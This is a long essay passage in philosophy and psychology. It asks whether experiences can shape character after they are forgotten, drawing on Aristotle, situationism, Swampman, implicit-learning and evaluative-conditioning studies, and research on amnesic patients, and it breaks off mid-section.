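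Aristotle's claim that people become just by doing just acts seems circular, because only a just person could do them. He replied that a pupil can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone tells him what to write, without being a grammarian. In the same way, a learner can do just acts before he is just. To act as a just person does, he must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. The right kind of choice and the firm character come from doing just acts often.

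On this account, people don't need to remember the repetitions that formed a trait. Aristotle compares the virtues with bodily strength, which comes from taking plenty of food and exercise, whether or not the person remembers the meals. He also judges whether someone has acquired a trait by their present feelings rather than their past. A man who abstains from pleasures is temperate if he enjoys abstaining, but not if he resents it. Henri Bergson and Bertrand Russell later distinguished "habit memory" from recollection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory, and what Aristotle's lyre player retains from practice would count as habit memory.

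Memory matters elsewhere in Aristotle's ethics. Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that good habits give people the right aims, but that people also need experience (*empeiria*) to recognise what a situation calls for and how to achieve those aims. Aristotle's example is someone who knows that light meat is healthy but doesn't know which meats are light, and so can't make anyone well. He also contrasts professional soldiers, who have experience without good habits, with citizen soldiers, who have good habits without the experience. He says that experience forms from many memories of the same thing, so memory helps to produce practical wisdom. The separate memories may not have to last after the experience has formed. Jimenez agrees with scholars who take experience to consist in abilities to recognise things and act on them, and a cook may still be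 able to recognise a good bird long after forgetting the ones she learned on.

The dog bite doesn't fit Aristotle's account well, because it happened once and the girl did nothing to bring it about. But it may have started a process that fits better. If the bite made her run away from dogs, she then practised running away for years, and perhaps also avoided parks, farms and the houses of friends with pets. This could have made her timid in general. She may well remember much of it, and so know a good deal about how she became timid without knowing why she first started running from dogs.

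### An argument that character can outlast its record

Aristotle's account and the analysis of dispositions suggest the following argument:

1. Character traits are standing dispositions.
2. A disposition can persist and operate without any memory of its origin.
3. Experience forms some character traits.
4. Therefore, experience can shape character in ways that outlast the subject's record of the experience.

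As it stands, the argument is invalid. It has the same form as arguing that dogs can fly because some animals can fly and dogs are animals. Some dispositions might survive without memory while the traits that experience forms do not. And some dispositions do seem to depend on memory. For example, a man who won't speak to his brother because of a quarrel over their father's will may become friendly again once dementia makes him forget the quarrel. The conclusion requires at least one trait that experience formed and that does not depend on memory in this way.

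Lewis's definition allows such a trait, because the property B need not contain any information about its own origin. The imaginary animal that stored only an average of its encounters shows how this could work. Whether humans are like that animal is an empirical question, and the most direct evidence comes from people with amnesia who acquire likes and fears without recalling how.

Aristotle's evidence that experience forms traits is not very strong. He remarks that if people were born good or bad at building, there would be no need for teachers, and he applies the same reasoning to courage and justice. But people who have often faced danger may be braver than others because they were already brave and sought it out. And even if training can change a trait, it may not explain most of the differences between people. The argument here requires a much weaker claim than Aristotle's. Experience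 need only have made some difference to one trait in one person, which has almost certainly happened.

The person need not have chosen any part of the process. Fileva argues in *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?* that largely unchosen reactions such as disgust can underlie morally significant traits. Suppose that an illness in early childhood left a man disgusted by sickrooms. He might grow up to neglect his friends whenever they were ill, and they would reasonably think this a character fault, whether or not he remembered its cause.

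### Do people have broad traits?

The philosopher John Doris doubts that broad traits explain much of what people do. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, he accepts that attributing a trait to someone partly means saying that she is disposed to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, but he argues that such attributions very often predict and explain behaviour badly because behaviour is extraordinarily sensitive to the situation. In *Possibility of Virtue*, Alzola contrasts this with Gilbert Harman's more radical view that the traits virtue ethicists describe do not exist. Philosophers call both positions situationism.

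In a 1973 experiment that situationists often cite, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who believed they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Each student passed the man only once, so the experiment could not show whether those who stopped would also have been more helpful than the others on other days.

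A trait could be almost useless for predicting a single act and still make a large difference over a lifetime. Suppose that people's honesty in any one situation correlates only 0.2 with their honesty in any other, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Knowing that a man returned a lost wallet would then tell us little about whether he cheats at cards. Now suppose that researchers average each person's behaviour over n situations and compare it with the person's average over another n. The correlation becomes

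0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)),

which is 0.56 for 5 situations and 0.86 for 25. These figures are only an illustration, and the formula assumes that every pair of situations is equally closely related. Doris could also reply that we usually appeal to character to explain a particular act, and for that the low figure is the relevant one.

Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), objects that situationists look for isolated traits, while virtue ethicists are concerned with a person's character as a whole, including her desires, beliefs, goals and values, and how she reasons about them. Counting how many students stop to help a sick man doesn't show whether a student who hurries past is indifferent to him or cares a great deal about keeping his word to the people who are waiting. On this conception, it is harder for a forgotten experience to shape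 character, because it has to affect how the person's motives work together and not only one of her reactions.

If Doris is right about broad traits, the argument still applies to narrow ones, such as being honest about money or timid around dogs. Alvarez notes that situationists doubt robust traits, not local ones. But then the conclusion is much less interesting, because a forgotten past could have given the woman separate tendencies, and there might be nothing more general for it to have shaped.

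### Whether habit is enough

Another objection comes from Aristotle's definition of virtue as a state concerned with choice, found in a mean that a rational principle determines. Some Aristotelians infer that habit alone cannot produce virtue because it doesn't give people a grasp of reasons. A man might recoil from lying because his father punished him harshly for it before he was three, but have forgotten the punishments and see nothing wrong with lies. He would reliably tell the truth, but he wouldn't choose to do so for its own sake, so by Aristotle's standard he would not be honest.

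However, the reasons he lacks are reasons for telling the truth, which have nothing to do with his childhood. His brother, who had the same upbringing and has forgotten it just as completely, may tell the truth because he sees that lies injure the people who trust them. The brother can't say how he came to care about this, but Aristotle doesn't require him to. Aristotle holds that knowledge counts for little in possessing the virtues, compared with choosing well and having a firm character.

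The objection may also draw too sharp a line between habit and reason. According to *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos*, it is misleading to call Aristotle's habituation "non-rational". Jimenez cites Myles Burnyeat's view that Aristotle's great discovery was that "practice has cognitive powers". A child who shares her toys because her parents insist may discover what is good about sharing by doing it, and she can keep this understanding after she has forgotten the toys. In any case, the objection concerns only virtue. People can be timid, irritable or easily moved to tears without grasping any reasons, and many people would count these traits as part of character.

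### Learning from an event and being changed by it

Suppose instead that the dog had knocked the girl over without biting her, and that she had hit her head on the pavement and been left irritable for the rest of her life by the concussion. An event she cannot remember would have changed her character, but she would have learned nothing from it. A falling branch could have had the same effect, even if she had been asleep. If the claim that forgotten experience shapes character covered such cases, it would be true but would have little to do with experience.

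We can exclude them by requiring that an experience forms a disposition only if the disposition depends on what the subject experienced, so that a different experience would have led to a correspondingly different disposition. The bite satisfies this condition. If a goose had bitten the girl, she would probably have become afraid of geese, and if the dog had licked her hand, she might have grown fond of dogs. This comparison has to leave out her mother's warnings and anything else that would have made her afraid of dogs without the bite. The halving rule also satisfies the condition, because a different encounter leaves the animal with a different V. A concussion is more like the rule V ← 0.2, which gives the same result however the encounter went.

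The trait must also depend on the bite through what she perceived and felt. Suppose the bite became infected and a high fever damaged her brain, which made her timid. A deeper bite might have caused a worse fever and made her more timid, so her timidity would vary with how bad the bite was. But the same would be true if she had been under anaesthetic when the dog bit her. The bite changed her character through its effects on her body, and her experience of it contributed nothing.

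A disposition can also depend on only a broad feature of an experience. Some children might become jumpy after any severe fright, whether from a dog, a fire or a shouting adult. Their jumpiness depends on being frightened but not on what frightened them. It is still an effect of experience, but it is closer to the concussion than a fear of dogs is, and nobody could infer from it that a dog was the cause. A fear of dogs reveals more about its cause, but it too can depend on an experience in the required way even when the record of that experience is lost.

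### Swampman

Donald Davidson's best-known thought experiment, from 1987, concerns someone with a full set of dispositions but no past. In the story, which Millikan (2014) quotes in *On Swampkinds*, Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body is reduced to its elements, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. In the longer extract in Language Log's *Retraction Watch*, this Swampman leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell him from Davidson.

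Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic. If he was right, Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions from the first moment, just as an exact copy of a fragile glass would be fragile. If Davidson had been afraid of dogs because one bit him, Swampman's pulse would also jump at the sight of a dog, although nothing has ever bitten Swampman. A disposition can therefore operate without the past that would normally explain it, not just without a memory of that past. So the woman's fear alone cannot logically guarantee that she was ever bitten. This is no reason to doubt that she had a childhood, because coincidences on this scale don't happen.

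Davidson argued that Swampman could not recognise anyone, because it had never known anyone, and he did not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. If it has no thoughts, Swampman has Davidson's racing pulse and handshake but not his honesty, because it cannot care about the truth. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses the opposite intuition, that a randomly formed duplicate of a normal human being would have mental states with content. People who share this intuition could call Swampman honest from the start, unless Alvarez is right that it would first have to show honesty.

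*Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the story undermines itself because it ignores the fact that Swampman comes into existence suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. This may well be a problem for the claim that he could simply carry on with Davidson's life. It matters less for the question of how experience forms dispositions, which requires only a creature that has dispositions and no past.

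Swampman's fear of dogs does not depend on any experience of his own, because he has had none. It doesn't depend on Davidson's experience either. If Davidson had grown up loving dogs, the lightning could still have produced the same frightened creature, since the two matched only by chance. Suppose instead that a machine scans Davidson and builds a copy. If Davidson had loved dogs, the copy would have loved them too, so its fear depends on Davidson's experience. But the dog bit Davidson years before the machine made the copy. To exclude the copy, the condition must also require that the experience was the subject's own. Whether Davidson's childhood counts as the copy's own depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

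## Learning without awareness of what was learned

The woman who fears dogs was probably well aware of the dog and the pain when she was bitten at the age of two, but she has since lost the memory. People can also remember their experiences without knowing what they learned from them. A man who moved from London to Glasgow two years ago may remember dozens of conversations with his neighbours but have no idea that his vowels have shifted towards theirs. Psychologists call this implicit learning, which means picking up a regularity without being aware of what one has learned.

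Most participants in experiments on implicit learning are like the man in Glasgow. They can describe the session, which ended a few minutes ago, so they have not forgotten the experience. Their results are still relevant because if experience can form a disposition without giving people any knowledge they could state, the disposition does not need such knowledge and could outlast it. The cause is also much clearer than with a childhood bite, because the researcher decides who gets which experience.

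### Letter strings and repeating lights

In *Implicit Learning*, Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues trace the term "implicit learning" to a 1967 report by Arthur Reber, who wanted to study something like language learning in the laboratory. In early studies of this kind, according to Macmillan's *Implicit Learning*, a textbook chapter, participants memorised 15 or 20 strings of letters that looked like nonsense. Nobody told them that a set of rules, called an artificial grammar, had generated the strings. In the test that became standard, the experimenter then tells participants that there were rules, without saying what they were, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules.

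Such a grammar works like a railway map with a letter on each stretch of track. Every string starts at station A, where M leads to B and V leads to C. From B, T loops back to B and X leads to C. From C, V leads to B and R ends the string. The map allows MXR, MTTXR and VVXR, but not MRTX, because no track marked R leaves B. Participants see the strings but not the map. They typically sort about 65 per cent of new strings correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, although they usually can't describe the rules and often say they were guessing. Arthur Reber concluded that they had formed an unconscious representation of the grammar.

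Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, proposed the simpler explanation that people consciously remember some of the letter pairs they have seen. One group studied whole strings, and another studied only a list of the pairs in those strings. The two groups judged new strings equally well. In the railway example, someone who knows the pairs will reject MRTX, because MR and RT never occur, but will wrongly accept MXVR, in which every pair is familiar but the order is impossible.

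Even limited knowledge of pairs can produce the usual score. Suppose that half the test strings are ungrammatical, and that a participant spots an impossible pair in 60 per cent of those and guesses on the rest of the test. She gets 80 per cent of the ungrammatical strings right and 50 per cent of the grammatical ones, or 65 per cent overall. If the experimenter asks her for the rules, she can't state any, and she may not think to answer, "I don't remember seeing M next to R." Her failure to state the rules shows that she is unaware of the grammar, but she may never have learned it.

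Perruchet and Pacteau had another reason to doubt that people can learn a grammar without awareness. Evidence had accumulated that people need awareness even to learn the simple relation between two events in a conditioning experiment, so it would be strange if they could learn a whole grammar without it.

Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer published a task in 1987 that does not involve judging anything. A light comes on in one of four places, the participant presses the matching key as fast as she can, and the next light comes on. The lights follow a fixed sequence over and over, for example 4-2-3-1-3-2-4-3-2-1, but nobody tells her so. She gets faster, as anyone does with practice at pressing keys, so the experimenter then switches to a random order to see how much of the gain depends on the sequence. Participants reliably slowed down at the switch, as Frensch and Miner (1994) report. When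 they had to recall the sequence or predict the next light, their answers showed that they had not necessarily been aware of it. Nissen and Bullemer concluded that there is an implicit mode of learning. (They also found sequence learning in patients with severe amnesia.)

People may also be learning fragments in this task. In the example sequence, 3 always follows 4-2 and 1 always follows 2-3. Only 3-2 can be followed by more than one light. Someone who has picked up a few of these triplets will respond faster to some lights without knowing the whole sequence. The learning does seem to require attention. It almost disappeared when Nissen and Bullemer had people count tones at the same time, although later researchers found that this doesn't happen with every kind of sequence.

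### Learning to like a cartoon character

Evaluative conditioning changes how much people like something by pairing it with something pleasant or unpleasant, so it is closer to a fear of dogs than faster key presses are. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether people have to notice the pairing. *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning* (Olson and Fazio, 2001) describes an early experiment in which participants saw the words "Swedish" and "Dutch" while the experimenter read out pleasant words with one and unpleasant words with the other. Afterwards they rated the nationality paired with pleasant words more favourably. But when another psychologist, Page, questioned participants more thoroughly, he found the effect only in those who had guessed what the experiment was about. They may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted.

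Olson and Fazio therefore tried to hide the pairings. They told 45 female students that the experiment was about video surveillance. Over 430 trials, words and pictures appeared on a screen, alone or in pairs, for a second and a half at a time. The students had to press a key whenever they saw a certain target. Two little-known Pokémon characters were mixed in with the other items. One appeared 20 times beside something pleasant, such as puppies or a hot fudge sundae, and the other 20 times beside something unpleasant, such as a cockroach. Olson and Fazio varied which character appeared with the pleasant items, so a preference would depend on the pairings the student had seen.

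The students rated the character from the pleasant pairs 0.64 points higher on average, on a scale from −4 to +4. When asked how confident they were that each character had appeared with particular items, they were no more confident about the true pairings than about false ones. In a second experiment with 56 students, Olson and Fazio added a sorting task that measures how easily people group a character with pleasant or unpleasant words. Six students mentioned noticing a pairing, but the other 50 still favoured the expected character on both measures.

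Twenty years later, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,478 participants, in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*. They published their analysis plan in advance and had Olson and Fazio approve the procedure. They used four rules for identifying and excluding participants who had been aware of the pairings. The table gives standardised effects, which are the average preference divided by how much people's preferences vary.

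| Who counts as aware | Participants left | Effect on liking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who correctly describes both pairings in answer to open questions (Olson and Fazio's rule) | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| Anyone who mentions any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Anyone who agrees, when told what the pairings may have been, that this happened | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
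| Anyone who agrees and also picks the right characters with more confidence than a guess | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |

Under Olson and Fazio's own rule, the effect was small (0.12) but statistically significant. If preferences follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 leaned towards the character from the pleasant pairs, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The effect was not significant under the other rules. But the four results did not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not show that the choice of rule matters.

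In a reply that Moran and colleagues printed with the article, Olson and Fazio called this an unqualified replication. They pointed out that the effect was in the expected direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories under their rule, and in 10, 9 and 11 under the others. They also argued that the stricter rules may exclude people who had noticed nothing. A student who has come to like one character might guess for that reason that it was the one with the puppies, and the experimenters would count her as aware. This is a fair objection to the last rule in the table, under which people had to pick the characters, but it has less force against the second, because the open questions did not invite guessing.

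Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, reanalyzed the same data. Olson and Fazio had counted students as unaware if they described only one of the two pairings correctly, or if they mentioned the pairings without saying that some were pleasant and others unpleasant. When Kurdi and colleagues separated fully aware, partly aware and fully unaware participants, they found that the apparent effect in people counted as unaware came from those who were partly aware. They also found that the awareness measures were unreliable, which weakens any conclusion based on sorting people by them, including, to some extent, their own.

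Kurdi and colleagues object, more basically, that a question at the end of an experiment tests memory. A student might notice the cockroach beside the Pokémon, dislike the Pokémon for that reason, and have forgotten the cockroach when asked. Or she might remember it but not consider it "out of the ordinary", the phrase used in the first question. Other experimenters have therefore tried to prevent awareness during learning by showing the pairings very briefly, hiding them from conscious sight or placing them away from the centre of vision. These experiments have mostly found no change in liking. They are better evidence than a questionnaire, although hiding the pairing might also prevent any unconscious learning that depends on attention, as counting tones did in the experiment with the lights.

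This objection weakens the surveillance task as evidence of learning without awareness, but the task could still tell us about forgotten experience. A student who noticed the pairing, forgot it and kept the dislike would be like the woman who fears dogs, on a smaller scale. Kurdi and colleagues say that the task bears directly on whether people can acquire a liking without remembering the pairings that produced it. That depends on whether the students had really forgotten the pairings. The partly aware students had not entirely forgotten them, and the fully unaware students showed no convincing effect.

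### What a failed awareness test can show

To show that learning was unconscious, researchers usually have to find that people scored no better than chance on a test of awareness. David Shanks, Ben Newell, Miguel Vadillo and others have argued that many such findings only show that the test was too weak. A small experiment can easily miss knowledge that people have.

Suppose 20 people take an awareness test, and their slight awareness raises the true average score 3 percentage points above chance. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standardised effect is 3/10, or 0.3. The average of 20 scores has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the average must be about 2.1 standard errors, or roughly 4.7 points, from chance to be significant. Because the true average is 3 points above chance, the experiment will detect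 the awareness only about one time in four. If ten laboratories ran it, seven or eight would probably report, wrongly, that their participants had been unaware. Detecting the effect four times in five would take about 90 participants.

In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) reviewed 73 studies of contextual cueing, a task in which people search for a letter T among many Ls and report which way it is turned. Some displays are repeated, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. Afterwards they usually have to say which displays they have seen before, or guess where the T would be. If they do no better than chance, researchers conclude that the learning was implicit.

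Of the 181 statistical tests of awareness in the studies, 21.5 per cent were significant, when only about 5 per cent should have been if nobody had known anything. The other 78.5 per cent seem to support unconscious learning when taken one at a time, but people scored above chance in two thirds of the experiments, whether or not the difference was significant. From the 96 tests with enough detail to calculate an effect, Vadillo and colleagues estimated an average effect size of 0.31, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 0.37. With 16 participants, the median number, a test would detect an effect of that size about 21 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the proportion of tests that were significant.

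Significant results were more common in tests with more trials. If journals had preferred to publish significant results, the smallest and least precise tests should have produced the most of them. There is also no sign that a few experiments with fully aware participants raised the average. In *Regressive research*, Shanks points out that even the 67 experiments that each reported no significant awareness yield a combined effect of 0.16.

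A recognition effect of 0.31 may be enough to explain the gain in search speed, even though that gain usually has a standardised effect above 1, because search speed is often measured over more than 500 trials and recognition rarely over more than 40. People may also recognise only a few of the displays. Someone who recognises 2 of the 12 repeated displays and guesses at everything else will, on average, say "seen before" to 58 per cent of the repeated displays and 50 per cent of the new ones. *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing* reports similar figures from three experiments combined, in which 83 participants said "seen before" to 58.4 per cent of the repeated displays and 50.3 per cent of the new ones. That difference was only marginally significant, and in one of the paper's experiments people could not distinguish old displays from new ones.

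Some researchers try to avoid the problem by keeping only the people who scored at or below chance and showing that they learned as well. This doesn't work either, as Vadillo and colleagues illustrate with a simple model. Each person has a single amount of knowledge s, which varies between people with a mean and standard deviation of 1. It determines both how much faster she is on repeated displays and how well she does on the awareness test:

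gain in speed = 100s + 30e (in milliseconds)

awareness score = 0.3s + e

Here e stands for random error with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each measure. In this model, people gain 100 milliseconds on average and have an average awareness score of 0.3. About 39 per cent will score zero or less on the awareness test, mostly because of random error, but this group still gains about 72 milliseconds on average. A researcher could present them as people who learned without awareness, although the model contains no unconscious knowledge. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* makes the same criticism of experiments in which people learn to ignore a distracting item that tends to appear in one place.

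The statistics do not prove that all this learning is conscious. For each of the 96 tests, Vadillo and colleagues calculated whether the result fitted awareness or no awareness better. Most results favoured no awareness, which gives defenders of unconscious learning some encouragement, but they favoured it only slightly. At best, the results were typically about four times likelier if people knew nothing, whereas several tests strongly favoured awareness. Sixteen people answering a couple of dozen questions could hardly have produced strong evidence that knowledge was absent, even if it was.

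The defenders' best reply is that a positive awareness test shows that someone has conscious knowledge, but not that this knowledge makes her faster. Paul Reber (2013) argues that healthy people acquire conscious and unconscious memory at the same time, so it is a mistake to define implicit learning as whatever people learn outside awareness. If he is right, someone might recognise two displays but be faster because of something else she learned alongside them. The critics can answer that the gain in speed usually comes from only a few displays, as it would if she consciously remembered those few. But this does not establish that the displays she recognises are the ones on which she is faster. Evidence from people who cannot form the conscious memory would be much more helpful.

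The same statistics apply to the original surveillance experiment. Olson and Fazio's 45 students showed almost no memory for the pairings, but with a sample that size, the 95 per cent interval for memory extends to a standardised effect of about 0.29. The effect on liking was only 0.31, so the test could have missed a memory effect nearly as large.

### How far the tasks reach

Even if the critics are right about all of these experiments, most participants could not have explained what they had learned. Someone who recognises 2 of 12 repeated displays has some conscious knowledge, but she would probably not mention those displays if asked why she had got faster. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that experience can change how people respond in ways they can't fully explain, even a few minutes later. It is much less certain that experience can do so without their being aware of anything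 relevant.

The learned responses are narrow. People become a little better at sorting strings of consonants, press one sequence of keys faster, or prefer one cartoon character to another. Experimenters usually measure these effects in the same session and seldom check whether they last until the following week. The students could dislike the Pokémon paired with cockroaches without disliking other characters, and these tasks do not test whether such a preference could develop into a character trait.

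Olson and Fazio thought that the same process might produce much stronger attitudes outside the laboratory, such as racial prejudice from years of unflattering portrayals in the media. In *The Implicit Misattribution Model of Evaluative Conditioning*, March, Olson and Fazio suggest how this could work. A cockroach arouses a brief feeling of disgust, and someone who sees it beside an unfamiliar face may mistake the face for the source of the feeling. On this view, the size of the effect depends on how easily people confuse the cockroach and the face as sources of the feeling, so the effect could be larger elsewhere than in one weak laboratory result. Many small effects could also add up over a childhood, but a laboratory session cannot show that they do.

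A child who hears her parents sneer whenever a certain group of people comes up also has far more opportunity to notice the pattern than a student watching for a target on a screen. If she notices it and comes to share her parents' contempt, she has not learned that contempt implicitly, even if by forty she can't remember any of their remarks.

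## Preferences, fears and skills acquired by people with amnesia

A student in the surveillance experiment might have noticed the cockroach and then forgotten it, or remembered it without thinking it worth mentioning. Studies of people with severe anterograde amnesia leave less room for these doubts. Such people can't form lasting memories of new events, usually because of damage to the hippocampus or connected structures, but many can still converse, reason and describe their lives before the injury. A researcher can give a patient an experience, record what happened, and ask about it an hour or a month later. If the patient remembers nothing but behaves differently than he would have without the experience, it has changed him without leaving a memory he can retrieve.

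The woman who fears dogs probably remembered the bite for a while, but a person with amnesia may never have stored the event. Studies of people with amnesia therefore reveal little about what happens to old memories in a healthy brain. They can still show whether someone can acquire and keep a fear, preference or skill without being able to recall how they acquired it.

### Pinpricks, mirrors and letter strings

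The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described the best-known case in 1911. One of his patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. She did not recognise the staff who looked after her every day. Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her hand. She soon forgot the pain, but when he reached for her hand again, she pulled it away. When pressed for a reason, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, but she did not recognise this thought as a memory.

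This is only an anecdote about one woman. To find out what she had learned, Claparède would have needed to test whether she also avoided other people's hands, and whether similar patients who had not been pricked ever avoided hands too. Her remark about pins also complicates the case, because it suggests that she had kept a fact as well as a reflex and had forgotten only how she learned the fact.

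A much better documented case is that of H.M., whose surgeon had removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. In work published in 1962, Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, asked him to trace a star, keeping his pencil between two outlines, while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the hand seems to go the wrong way. H.M. did it ten times a day for three days. He made fewer and fewer errors and kept most of his improvement overnight, but he did not remember having done the task before. People with Korsakoff's syndrome can acquire a similar skill. *Visuoperceptual learning in alcoholic Korsakoff syndrome* notes that researchers have consistently found that these patients carry over what they learn when they practice reading mirror-reversed text.

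In 1992 Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire gave amnesic patients the artificial grammar task. The patients sorted new strings about as well as healthy people did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Knowlton and her colleagues concluded that people do not sort new strings by remembering particular old ones.

But a single weak memory might explain both results. Suppose each string appears twice during training, while the pair VX appears in a dozen different strings. A patient with a poor memory could still learn something about VX from so many repetitions, and this would help with new strings. To recognise an old string, the patient has to tell it apart from others that contain the same pairs, and seeing it twice may not be enough. In 2001, Annette Kinder and David Shanks reproduced the pattern with a simulated network that had only one memory, which learned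 more slowly in the amnesic version. H.M. is harder to explain this way, because he traced thirty stars and still did not remember tracing any.

### Likes and dislikes

Likes and dislikes are closer than skill at tracing stars to dispositions such as a fear of dogs. In *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985) played unfamiliar melodies to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and to two comparison groups of similar age and education: alcoholics without the syndrome and people who were not alcoholics. Five minutes later, they tested everyone's preferences among old and new melodies. Having heard a melody before increased the patients' liking for it as much as it did the other groups', although the patients were significantly worse at recognising which melodies were old.

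The patients may still have recognised some of the melodies, so memory could have contributed to their preferences. This was less likely in a second experiment, in which the same people saw photographs of two men and learned invented life stories that made one seem good and the other bad. About 20 days later, the patients recalled virtually nothing of the stories, yet 78 per cent of them preferred the good man. They also rated the bad man less favourably, though less extremely than the comparison groups did. Healthy people could use both their feelings and their memory of the stories, which may be why their opinions were stronger.

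The strength of the evidence that 78 per cent of patients picked the good man depends on how many patients there were. In a group of nine, for example, 78 per cent would be seven people, and if all nine had chosen at random, at least seven would have picked him about 9 per cent of the time. The patients also rated the good man more favourably, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but these ratings come from the same few people as the choices.

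Korsakoff's syndrome may also affect emotional judgement. In *Judgment and memory performance for emotional stimuli*, Labudda, Todorovski and colleagues (2008) found that patients had trouble classifying neutral material as neutral and remembered emotional material no better than neutral material. This could help explain why Korsakoff patients' ratings of the two men were less extreme. It does not explain why they preferred the good one, because a general difficulty with neutral material would not favour either man.

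The patient known as Boswell had much more extensive damage. He had lost the medial parts of both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus and the amygdala (a structure important for learning fear), along with neighbouring areas of cortex. He could no longer learn any new facts or faces. Even so, *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* (Tranel and Damasio, 1993) reports that he unconsciously associated new people with how pleasantly or unpleasantly they behaved.

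Leading Indicator's *Subliminal social motivation*, a second-hand account, describes an experiment with a patient of Damasio's whom it calls David and who appears to be Boswell. Over a week, David repeatedly met three people. One was warm and cheerful, one was neutral, and one was cold and abrupt and made him sit through boring tests. Afterwards he recognised none of them in photographs. When the researchers asked whom he would go to for help and who was his friend, he chose the kind person 80 per cent of the time and never chose the unkind one. If he had chosen at random, he would have picked each person about a third of the time.

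The patient might have liked one face from the start, in which case asking him repeatedly would have produced a high score without any learning. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the unpleasant role to a pleasant young woman he would ordinarily have liked. Also showing him the photographs before the week began, or repeating the experiment with new people in different roles, would make the test more convincing.

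Tranel and Damasio argue that only a patient like Boswell can show this kind of learning clearly, because in someone whose ability to learn facts is normal or only partly impaired, remembered facts will influence the choices. This doubt applies to Johnson and colleagues' patients. A patient could forget virtually all of a man's life story, remember only that he did something nasty, and still choose correctly from that fact alone.

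### A fear without the facts

In 1995 Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, examined fear and factual memory in the same people. They repeatedly showed patients a signal, such as a slide of a particular colour, followed by a startlingly loud horn, while other signals came without the horn. They then measured whether the signal alone made the patients sweat slightly, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. They also asked the patients which signals had come before the horn. Three patients had damage on both sides of the brain, but in different places:

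| Damaged area | Skin responded to the signal | Knew which signal came before the horn |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

The patient with damage to the hippocampus was in much the same position as the woman who fears dogs. His body reacted to the signal, but he did not know that a horn had ever followed it.

His result alone would fit the explanation that both abilities depend on a single memory and the skin response requires less of it. In that case, though, anyone who knew the facts should also have shown the skin response, just as anyone who can lift 50 kilos can lift 20. The patient with damage to the amygdala knew the facts and did not respond. One weak memory can't produce both patterns, so the experiment is better evidence for separate systems than grammar learning is. (It is still possible that damage to the amygdala prevents the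 skin from responding as usual without affecting what the patient learns.)

The third patient, like Boswell, had lost the amygdala and the hippocampus on both sides, but Boswell learned whom to like, while the third patient did not learn to react to the signal. The two experiments differed in many ways, and two people are too few to support much of a conclusion. But if the difference is real, learning to prefer a kind person does not depend on the same structures as learning to react to a warning of something unpleasant. We could then learn little from Boswell's choices about how the woman acquired her fear.

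All of these patients had brain damage, but a healthy brain may also be able to learn a fear without storing the surroundings in which it arose. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, report something similar in healthy rats. They put eight rats in a tank of water ten times over eight minutes, which is very stressful for them, then immediately gave them ten electric shocks in a box, each paired with a tone. Other rats received the shocks without the swimming. A day later, both groups froze when they heard the tone, but the rats that had swum showed no fear of the box. Damage to the hippocampus has the same effect in rats, and Diamond and colleagues suggest that prolonged stress temporarily prevents the hippocampus from storing new memories.

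A badly frightened person might therefore learn to fear dogs but poorly remember the garden where one attacked her. But the rats' failure to fear a box differs from failing to recall an episode. Timing also matters. Rats that swam for only a minute just before the shocks feared both the tone and the box, so a sudden bite with no stress beforehand might well be remembered clearly. Diamond and colleagues even propose that a brief fright makes the hippocampus store details better at first.

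### Sadness that outlasts its cause

Emotions can also continue without a new trigger. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) showed sad film clips on one day and funny ones on another to patients with severe amnesia from damage to both hippocampi. The sad clips included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, and the funny ones included practical jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*.

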